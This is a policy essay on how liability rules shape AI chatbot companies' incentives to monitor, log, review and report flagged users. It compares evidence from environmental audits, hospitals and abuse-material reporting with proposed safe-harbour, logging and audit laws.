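In an early economic model of this question, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) found that strict liability gives people the right incentive to investigate dangers they may be creating, because someone who has to pay for all the harm also gains from finding out how to avoid it.

A hypothetical factory can check itself for leaks for $1,000. There is a 10 per cent chance of a leak that will do $50,000 of damage unless it is fixed for $10,000. There is also a 20 per cent chance of a different leak that will do $20,000 of damage but would cost $30,000 to fix, so it isn't worth fixing. If the factory always pays for its damage, it will check, because checking lowers its expected cost from $9,000 to $6,000, made up of $1,000 for the check, $1,000 for repairs and $4,000 for the leak it leaves alone.

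Shavell's model assumes that investigating does not make a lawsuit or fine more likely. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) drops that assumption. It examines companies that inspect their own sites for breaches of environmental law, and whose reports can later help the regulator.

Suppose the regulator discovers the factory's leaks 50 per cent of the time if the factory has investigated, but only 20 per cent of the time if it has not. The regulator sets the fine at twice the damage, so a factory that has investigated expects to pay for the full damage of any leak it leaves unrepaired. The factory now expects to pay only $3,600 in fines if it skips the check, while its expected cost with the check is still $6,000. It therefore skips the check, even though checking would save society $3,000.

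Pfaff and Sanchirico give two reasons for this. A factory that investigates is more likely to be fined for harm that was not worth fixing. It also gains too little from fixing the rest, since it would probably have escaped a fine by not investigating.

In one real case, the brewer Coors reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would not have known about the emissions without the review.

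*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) had already found a similar problem with employee crime. American law generally holds a company liable for crimes its employees commit at work, even if the company forbade them. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter (*NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*), Arlen said that this rule "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate".

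Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate the problem with a firm deciding whether to monitor its staff. If it doesn't monitor, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine would not help, because it would increase the expected fines in both cases by the same proportion.

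Monitoring deters some offences and exposes others. Arlen and Kraakman show that a firm will do some monitoring if the deterrent effect is larger. But a fine high enough to make the firm monitor adequately would also make it spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

Arlen and Kraakman propose basing liability at least partly on whether the firm did its duty to monitor, investigate and report. A firm that knows it will escape a fine by monitoring properly has no reason to fear what it finds. They argue that even if courts set the duty too high or too low, it will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. But a firm that meets its duty does not pay for the harm that still happens, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity. They therefore prefer a combined system, with heavy penalties that are reduced but not eliminated for firms that monitor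 and report.

Negligence already resembles the duty-based system because, in principle, an AI company that monitors with reasonable care owes nothing for the attacks it fails to prevent. The economic argument against liability is therefore much weaker for negligence than for strict liability, but only if courts are willing to find that a company was careless not to look. If the company's duty begins only when an employee reads a flag, the company can avoid the duty by ensuring that no employee reads flags.

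Pfaff and Sanchirico would set higher fines for firms that did not investigate. A regulator often can't tell how hard a firm looked, so they propose three substitutes for that information. The first is how the regulator found the problem. In their example, the regulator catches 30 per cent of violations by firms that investigated and 15 per cent of violations by firms that did not. Among the violations it catches, it finds a revealing internal document in 70 per cent of cases where the firm investigated and 20 per cent of cases where it did not, so such a document is a sign that the firm investigated.

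For both kinds of firm, the expected fine equals the harm caused if the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there is not. (The article gives the first figure as one-third, but its probabilities require one and a third.) A firm therefore pays much less when an incriminating record exists, which is the reverse of the usual effect.

The second substitute is a lower fine for companies that report their own violations. Companies might respond by disclosing minor problems to distract the regulator from serious ones. The third, called inverse negligence, adds a penalty when the regulator finds a harm that the company would have fixed had it known. An AI company would then pay more for an unread flag that any reviewer would have acted on.

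### What happened with pollution audits?

By 2000, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, 21 American states had passed laws that gave companies some form of privilege for their environmental audits. Some of these laws also granted immunity for violations that a company found and corrected. If companies had been avoiding audits for fear that the records would be used against them, audits should have become more common in those states.

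The evidence for this is mixed. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed industrial facilities in 1998 and found no significant difference in auditing between states with these laws and states without them. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90 per cent of the companies that ran audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. Both surveys relied on self-reports, but they suggest that the threat of inspection can encourage companies to look for violations as well as discourage them.

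In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found support for both sides. They studied facilities that could report their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in return for lower penalties. Facilities were more likely to report violations if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed, but also if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. The study measured disclosure, which is easier to observe than how hard a company looked for violations.

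The EPA's policy waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly, corrects it and meets several other conditions. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the cases that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations tended to be minor, and were more often failures to file paperwork than actual pollution. The companies may have had few serious violations, or they may have kept quiet about them. An AI company offered similar terms might also report mostly trivial flags and few of the embarrassing ones.

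U.S. Bank's decision to stop testing transactions below its alert threshold is stronger evidence that a company may avoid inconvenient information. But the bank already had a legal duty to monitor, and it was short of investigators. The case shows that such a duty needs enforcement, not that the bank would have looked harder if it had faced less liability.

### What happened in hospitals?

In 2006, Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada to test part of the common claim that doctors hide mistakes because they fear lawsuits. Attitudes to disclosure were similar in both countries, although their malpractice systems differ and patients sue less often in Canada. Of the doctors surveyed, 98 per cent agreed that they should tell patients about serious errors. Doctors' estimates of their chance of being sued were not associated with their support for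 disclosure. The researchers suggested that medical culture might be a bigger obstacle than the law.

Doctors in that survey answered questions about telling patients, not about filing internal reports, and they may not do what they say they should. In another 2006 study, Sue Evans and colleagues asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia why staff failed to report incidents. The most common barrier was a lack of feedback, which 58 per cent of the doctors and 62 per cent of the nurses identified. If content reviewers react the same way, a company that ignores their flags could end up with fewer of them even if nobody is worried about a lawsuit.

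Openness may also cost less than companies expect. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when its care was at fault. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the decline.

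These studies are only a rough guide to AI. Companies conduct environmental audits occasionally, and nurses have to fill in incident reports, whereas a classifier can create thousands of log entries a day automatically. Fear of liability would more likely affect the decisions a manager makes once for the whole system, such as which categories to detect, how long to keep scores and whether reviewers must write down their reasons. Offering money could also settle a dispute with a patient injured in surgery much more easily than one with the families of people killed by a stranger.

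The reporting of child sexual abuse material is a closer comparison. American law requires online services to report apparent abuse material once they actually know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Although this rule gives companies a reason not to search, Meta's services made about 30.6 million reports in 2023 and Google made nearly 1.5 million, mostly because they chose to search. Apple made 267. We can't attribute Apple's low number to fear of liability, because the companies' services are quite different and Apple had dropped a plan to scan users' photos after objections about privacy. Still, the figures show that large companies may search extensively even when the law doesn't require it, and that a company like Apple can lawfully find very little.

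### Would more liability make chatbots less safe?

Lior (2026) raises the same worry about chatbots in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, warning that companies might reduce their monitoring because "what they do not know cannot make them liable". She proposes limiting the duty to warn to flags that a person has reviewed. This could worsen the incentive problem at the review stage, since a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. Her proposal would work much better if courts could also find a company careless for leaving serious flags unread.

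Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, go further. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that liability is likely to harm the people it is meant to protect:

1. More than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and many of them would not go to a therapist or call a crisis line.
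2. No company can prevent every suicide among so many users.
3. If a company can be liable for any conversation later linked to a death, it will choose the response that is easiest to defend, such as repeating a crisis-line number or ending the conversation.
4. These responses can make some users feel ashamed or frustrated, and they may stop talking about how they feel.
5. The company also has less reason to invest in better detection, because each improvement creates new legal risk.

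Miers and Yeh therefore suggest a liability shield similar to Section 230, together with public funding for better detection. They cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92 per cent of those said the advice was helpful. These figures are self-reported and do not show what would have happened without the chatbot, but they are a good reason not to treat every conversation about suicide as dangerous and shut it down.

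The third step has some support in existing law, since an automatic message is the obvious way to comply with California's SB 243. It describes negligence law less accurately, because a company is not liable in negligence just because someone died after a conversation. A ruling in favour of the Raine family, for example, might lead companies to do more than repeat the same advice, as Miers and Yeh want them to.

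The fifth step matters most for logging, but they offer little direct evidence for it. They point out that social media companies restricted discussion of suicide under regulatory pressure, which shows cautious moderation but not a decline in detection research. They also describe promising work on language models that detect signs of distress. That work has continued despite the lawsuits, though it might have gone faster without them.

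*More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, an article on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, cites *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because the service moderated its message boards. An earlier court had been more lenient with CompuServe, which did not moderate. A company therefore appeared to face less legal risk if it read nothing than if it tried to remove harmful posts. Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230, so nobody found out how many services would have stopped moderating.

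AI companies are likely to keep monitoring because they need records to fix faults, catch hackers and find out whether their classifiers work. Records of past flags also let a company show a jury how many similar flags came to nothing. However, engineers may need a log for only a few weeks, while a lawsuit may begin a year later. These needs therefore give a company much more reason to create a log than to keep it, and little reason to have reviewers record why they closed a case.

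The wilful blindness doctrine is also a limited safeguard, because it probably does not cover a company that decides to monitor everyone less. Mandatory recording would solve more of the problem, but the EU's rules and Canada's bill both leave large gaps for chatbots. In the United States, companies' incentive to monitor depends heavily on whether courts will penalise them for failing to do so.

### Have AI companies changed what they do?

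The public evidence since the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 points towards more monitoring and more referrals. OpenAI loosened its criteria for calling the police and promised to get better at finding banned users who return. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Sam Altman had also agreed to review old flagged cases under the new criteria and report any that met them. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this. Such a review would be unusually strong evidence against the worry that liability discourages logging, because it would create new records of cases OpenAI was perhaps wrong to close.

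We can't tell how much of this was due to liability. OpenAI said it had begun revising its criteria months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, and most of the suits over the attack were filed after its announcements. OpenAI was also under intense pressure from the Canadian government and the press, which may care more about a visible promise than a court would.

There is less evidence about retention. OpenAI resisted keeping and handing over large numbers of ChatGPT logs in the newspapers' copyright case, but it cited privacy, and the dispute was not about safety flags. There is no public evidence that an AI company has cut its safety monitoring or deleted flags sooner because of the negligence suits. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that has every reason to announce it will call the police more often has no reason to announce it has stopped saving scores below 0.60. Outsiders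 would probably learn of such a change only from a former employee or in discovery.

### Reporting too much

Liability can also push a company towards reporting people it has little reason to suspect. Előd Takáts analysed this problem for banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank decides whether to report a payment based on how suspicious it looks. The government uses the reports to choose which payments to investigate, and it fines the bank if an unreported payment turns out to be money laundering. As the fine rises, the bank also reports payments that look less suspicious. If the bank reports every payment, the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

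The same could happen with flagged users. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million users, a classifier flagged 90 people who were planning attacks and about 100,000 who were not, and reviewers narrowed these to 72 of the planners and about 1,000 others. Suppose the police can properly investigate 1,000 people a year and choose them at random from those referred. If the company refers only the people left after review, the police will reach about 67 planners. If it refers everyone the classifier flagged, they will reach about one planner.

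A company might still prefer to refer everyone because others bear most of the cost. On the same figures, about 0.09 per cent of unreviewed flags identify someone who is planning an attack, and half of those people go on to attack. If each attack causes $10 million of harm and victims win 20 per cent of their cases, ignoring a flag costs the company about $900 in expected damages, while a brief automated report might cost it $100. Yet in the earlier example, reporting unreviewed flags cost far more overall than it was worth, mostly because of the harm to innocent people.

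Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to give them a reason to be selective. His model fits AI imperfectly, because a company could send the police the whole conversation and its classifier's score, which would help them choose the most urgent cases. But the police would then be doing the company's triage, probably with less information about how often such scores are right.

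A mistaken report can do lasting damage. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, the *New York Times* reported in 2022, but Google still refused to restore the account. He lost years of family photographs, along with his email and phone number, which made it hard for the detective to reach him.

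Over-reporting can also discourage people from asking for help. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes an anonymous person who said ChatGPT had saved their life. The person wrote that being able to admit to suicidal thoughts without someone calling the police was "integral" to surviving. One account can't show how common this is. But if people like this stop confiding in chatbots, the company loses conversations in which it might have noticed a real emergency, and its log will contain no flags for the emergencies it missed.

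## Which rules would make ignored warnings count without punishing those who look?

A good rule would make a company pay when it carelessly ignores a warning, without leaving it worse off for having looked. This section tests five designs meant to do this on three invented chatbot companies. In each case, a user attacks a former workplace and badly hurts people.

- Alder does not monitor its users, so it has no flags.
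- Birch's software flagged the attacker. A reviewer found the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but a manager closed the case because a referral might attract bad publicity.
- Cedar's software also flagged the attacker. A reviewer read all 40 messages, concluded that the user was writing a crime novel, recorded why, and checked the account again a week later. The reviewer was wrong, but most careful reviewers would have decided the same.

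If each company owed the victims a duty of care, and a prompt referral would probably have prevented the attack, then under ordinary negligence law Birch would probably be liable and Cedar would probably not. Cedar would still have to defend its decision to jurors who know what happened next. Alder would avoid liability unless the court found that it was careless not to look.

### Mandatory logs and missing records

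A statute could list the records an operator must keep and require courts to presume that any missing record supported the claimant unless the operator proves otherwise. Under Rule 37(e), by contrast, a federal judge must find that the party who lost data intended to deprive the other side of it before telling jurors to presume the data was unfavorable to that party.

Florida already has a rule like this for hospitals. In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), a hospital lacked an adequate record of a woman's sterilisation operation. The state's Supreme Court held that if a hospital negligently fails to keep a record that a patient needs to prove her case, the hospital must prove that its staff were not careless.

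The best argument for applying this to AI is that only the operator can create the record. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), a draft for state legislators, points out that the most advanced developers have "functionally exclusive access" to evaluation results and control mechanisms. It seems fair for the party who controls the evidence to bear the risk that it is missing. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues for independently checked records made as events happen, because oversight otherwise starts too late.

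The main weakness is that a company can comply with an empty log if the statute requires operators to record only the flags their software raises. Alder's software raises none, so Alder would have nothing to record. The law would therefore also have to require some monitoring, such as a classifier for threats of violence that meets a minimum standard of accuracy.

A presumption about missing records also gives companies a reason to fill in every box, even with meaningless entries. A reviewer who must give a reason before closing a case may pick "no credible threat" from a menu. A short log that records the relationships a court needs to know about, such as who had the authority to intervene, would be more useful than an enormous one that omits them. Janssen predicts that recording more events will help less and less if those relationships are still missing.

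### Protection for following a written policy

Another design is a safe harbour, a rule that would protect a company from liability if it monitored its users, sorted flags by a written policy and recorded its reasons. Cedar would benefit most, because hindsight bias might lead a jury to find it careless even though its decision was reasonable.

American legislators have proposed several AI safe harbours, though these reward certification or published documents more than the handling of individual flags. One of the main advocates is Fathom, which hopes to become a certifier itself. As Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the idea, a company volunteers to meet a higher standard of care in an area such as children's safety, an independent organisation verifies that it does, and the company gets some protection from lawsuits.

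Fathom sponsored California's SB 813. Under an early version of the bill, certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025). In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered anything from the company or the software's developer. Birch could have used the same defence, because its manager ignored a danger but did not intend the attack.

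The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which contrary evidence could overcome. That presumption was later dropped too. By July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill would instead have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. It became law in September. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law requires a state agency to start selecting and regulating verifiers by January 2028. The summary no longer mentions any protection from liability.

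Ohio's House Bill 628 is a better test of the idea because it sets out in detail how a company would lose its protection. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains that a court would presume a company was not liable if a licensed organisation had verified its AI system for the type of risk that caused the injury. To overcome the presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence that one of the following helped cause the injury:

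- the company acted intentionally, wilfully or recklessly;
- it obtained the verification by misleading the verifier;
- it broke a promise to the verifier or a condition of the verification;
- it failed to tell the verifier about newly identified risks or known shortcomings in its safeguards;
- it failed to carry out a correction that the verifier had prescribed.

The note about bad publicity might be enough to prove that Birch was reckless. But if Birch had merely left the flag unread, the victims would probably lose unless Birch had promised the verifier to read such flags. Companies would therefore have a reason to promise as little as the verifier would accept.

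The bill's disclosure condition has a similar gap. It would cover a company like U.S. Bank, which knew from its own tests what it was missing, but not a company that never ran such tests and so had no known shortcoming to disclose. The bill had committee hearings in March 2026, at which Fathom testified in favour, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026).

Illinois's SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would require less. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that these harms include the death or serious injury of at least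 100 people. An attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge would fall well below that threshold. The bill went to a Senate committee in February, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws in August.

The RISE Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would give AI developers conditional immunity for their products' errors, according to the text on Congress.wiki. It concerns products that professionals use to serve clients, so it is more relevant to a hospital's alert software than to a chatbot that flags a violent user.

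Other states have been more cautious. Fathom (2026) reported that Virginia had ordered a study of independent verifiers and that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot programme.

### When a safe harbour becomes paperwork

The California Senate committee warned that certification with immunity would encourage a "check-the-box" approach to safety. Certifiers would compete for customers, so a strict one might lose business to a lenient one. A safe harbour meant to encourage companies to examine their products could also discourage them from doing so if only intentional misconduct removed the protection, because a company could not intend a harm it knew nothing about.

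In PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the lawyer Elena Gurevich criticizes SB 3444, saying liability would be "reduced to compliance rituals".

A narrower safe harbour could protect a particular decision instead of the whole company, so Birch could not qualify just by having an excellent policy. Cedar would need a log showing that its reviewer had opened the conversation and given a reason specific to it. It would also have to send a sample of closed cases to a second reviewer and show that the two usually agreed. This evidence would be harder to fake than a certificate, although two reviewers working under the same lax policy might agree on the wrong answer.

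The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed SB 813, argued that a safe harbour is unnecessary because courts can already consider whether a company met a sensible standard. That is a good objection to broad immunity, but it is less convincing in Cedar's case, because Cedar might spend years in court before a jury accepted its reasons.

A safe harbour would also do very little about Alder. Victims can rarely sue such a company successfully, so even complete immunity may not make it cheaper for the company to look.

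### Keeping safety analysis out of court

A legislature could create a privilege for studies of past cases and reports of near misses, as American law does for some hospital analyses. Claimants would still get the raw log, the reviewers' notes and the decisions. Cedar could then study why its reviewer mistook a plan for a novel and share the study with other companies, without having to give it to the victims' lawyers.

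The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would extend existing liability protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Those protections could help after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they are not designed for warnings that a user may hurt someone.

The best argument for a privilege is that companies could test themselves more safely. An AI company that re-reads its closed flags will find mistakes, and any it writes down may be used against it in court. But the same privilege could have kept a claimant from seeing U.S. Bank's tests, which were the best evidence that its thresholds were too high.

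Two conditions would reduce that problem. First, the privilege could end if the company did not fix a serious fault within a set time, say 90 days. This idea is borrowed from the airlines' flight-data programme. Second, the law should define a decision record as anything staff write about a flag while the company can still act on it. Otherwise Birch's lawyers might call the reviewer's recommendation "safety analysis" and withhold the most important document in the case.

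### Giving more weight to warnings that went further

Courts could also give a flag more weight as evidence the further it went inside the company, so that an unread score would count least and an overruled recommendation would count most. The weight would depend on how many people took the AI system's prediction seriously, whereas a related proposal by Mukherjee and Chang focuses on what the system could predict.

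The order makes sense statistically as well as legally. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million users, about 0.09 per cent of raw flags and 6.7 per cent of reviewed ones concerned someone planning an attack. If reviewers recommended calling the police in 300 of the 1,072 cases they kept, including 60 of the 72 real threats, their recommendations would be right 20 per cent of the time. A manager who overrules one is rejecting much better information than a company that leaves a raw flag unreviewed.

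Judges could adopt this approach without new legislation, because jurors already decide how much weight to give evidence. A standard jury instruction might explain the difference between a score that nobody read and a judgement that a person made.

Its main weakness is that companies could respond by keeping flags from being passed up. Birch might tell its reviewers to summarise the facts and never recommend anything. A flag that would have reached a manager would then stop with a reviewer or with software, and count for less in court. To prevent this, judges could ask how far a careful company would have sent the flag, and treat a ban on recommendations as a mark against the company.

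### Letting outsiders inspect the logs

All the designs so far work mainly after someone has been hurt. A regulator or independent auditor could instead inspect the log regularly and ask why particular warnings went unanswered. Keeping a copy of the log outside the company would also make it harder to delete or alter entries.

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require the very largest AI developers to hire a licensed verifier to assess, among other things, their "risk-monitoring, and mitigation of detected risks". The verifier could see unredacted records and would report to the government at least every six months. After each report, the process would run as follows:

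1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion.

Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A developer could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to answer it, and the government would know about the disagreement.

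The bill also gives verifiers a strong reason to put warnings in writing. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it assessed proves too dangerous, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would get broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic risks, but the verification section gives developers none. Like SB 53, the bill exempts the reports from public-records requests but does not make them privileged.

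The bill's main limit is that it covers only catastrophic risks, using SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds, so it would not require anyone to examine how Birch handled one dangerous user. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, although an employee may be the only person who knows that a manager ignored a warning.

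LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending before a House committee in early September. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Illinois has already enacted SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers. The audits check compliance with the state's safety law and also concentrate on catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. Two California bills that were still before the legislature in July, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would come closer to the present problem by requiring annual audits of companion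 chatbots.

Auditors may also be hard to find. Business groups that opposed another California bill called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures. They have an interest in avoiding audits, but their point is fair.

An auditor would have to choose carefully which flags to read. In the earlier example, reviewers dismissed about 99,000 flags, and only 18 of those concerned people planning attacks. An auditor who re-read 1,000 of the dismissed flags at random would have only about a 17 per cent chance of seeing any of the 18. The auditor should instead begin with overruled recommendations, accounts that the software flagged repeatedly, and the flags with the highest scores. A random sample would still help measure something common, such as how often reviewers gave no real reason.

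Audits every six months could still come in time to prevent some attacks. At least one would have taken place between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge attack, and an auditor who had read the reviewers' notes might have asked OpenAI to reconsider. But audits this infrequent would be no use against an attack planned for the following week.

### How the three companies would fare

The table assumes that the logging and inspection laws also require companies to monitor their users. After each semicolon is the company's likely response.

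| Rule | Alder, which did not look | Birch, which overruled its reviewer | Cedar, which reasonably dismissed the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Probably not liable; carries on as before | Probably liable; acts next time, or keeps fewer notes | Probably not liable, but may face a long lawsuit; may keep fewer notes |
| Mandatory logs | Liable unless it can rebut the presumption; starts monitoring | Liable on its own records; acts next time, or writes vaguer notes | Probably not liable; keeps recording its reasons |
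| Safe harbour for recorded decisions | Probably not liable; still does not monitor | Liable, because it ignored a credible warning; acts next time, or weakens its policy | Protected; keeps recording its reasons |
| Privilege for analysis | Probably not liable; carries on as before | Liable, because its decision stays open to claimants; acts next time and studies its mistake | Probably not liable; studies why its reviewer was misled |
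| Weight graded by distance travelled | Probably not liable; has another reason not to look | Liable on the strongest kind of evidence; acts next time, or discourages recommendations | Probably not liable; keeps reviewing flags |
| Outside inspection | Fined, but does not automatically owe damages; starts monitoring | Liable if no inspector gets the case reopened in time; rechecks overruled recommendations | Probably not liable; adds a second reviewer when a threat may be fiction |

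Birch is liable under every rule, so there is little need for new rules to hold it liable, provided its records survive. The rules differ much more in how they affect the other two companies. Only mandatory logging and outside inspection have much effect on Alder, and both depend on a duty to monitor. The safe harbour does the most to reassure Cedar.

Under some proposals, liability would not depend on what a company knew. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, even if nobody proves they were careless. Alder could not escape such a claim by pleading ignorance. But a workplace attack would rarely count as catastrophic under the bill, and the victims would still have to show that the model caused it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House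 Democrat's draft bill that would also make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

### Which designs work together?

The most promising combination of rules would require large chatbot companies to run a tested classifier and keep a short log, which an outside inspector would check. If a required record that the claimant needs is missing, the court would presume that it would have helped the claimant. If the record exists and shows a considered decision, the company would get the narrow safe harbour. A company in Cedar's position would then be better off with a complete log than without one, and Alder could no longer save money by not looking for warnings.

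The duty would have to exempt small companies, or at least demand less of them. A start-up with 5,000 users can't employ reviewers around the clock, and its classifier would have very few real threats to find.

A privilege for safety studies is harder to combine with a safe harbour, because Birch could show the jury its impressive written policy while withholding a study that found the policy missed half of all real threats. A company that claims the safe harbour should therefore give up the privilege for any study of the policy it relies on. The same principle already applies to legal advice.

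Inspection would also make the graded approach to evidence safer. If Birch's reviewers recommended 300 referrals one year and none the next, an inspector would notice, whereas a jury considering a single case probably would not.

### What it would cost users in privacy

Any rule that makes Alder monitor its users reduces their privacy. Lior warns that if the duty is too broad, governments could misuse what companies collect, and in some situations the surveillance might violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches. A statute that forced companies to search private messages and give the results to an inspector would raise the Fourth Amendment question directly.

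Lior expects that companies under a narrow duty would probably make conversations inaccessible unless a classifier flagged them. The law could require this. In the earlier example, the software flagged about 100,000 of 100 million users, so the company would keep conversations for only that 0.1 per cent and delete everyone else's on its usual schedule. The software would still have to scan everyone's messages, which some users would reasonably dislike even if no person ever saw them.

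Inspectors could work at the company's offices and read conversations with the names removed. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require on-site review and restrict copying during its compliance audits, though mainly to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Removing names is not always enough, because someone who describes their job, their town and their divorce may be easy to identify.

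The hardest choice is how long to keep a flag that a reviewer dismissed. In California, people generally have two years after an injury to sue, and the injury may come many months after the flag. To be useful in court, a log might therefore have to keep a harmless novelist's violent draft for three years. The company could delete the draft sooner and keep only the reviewer's note, but then a jury could not check whether the note was true.
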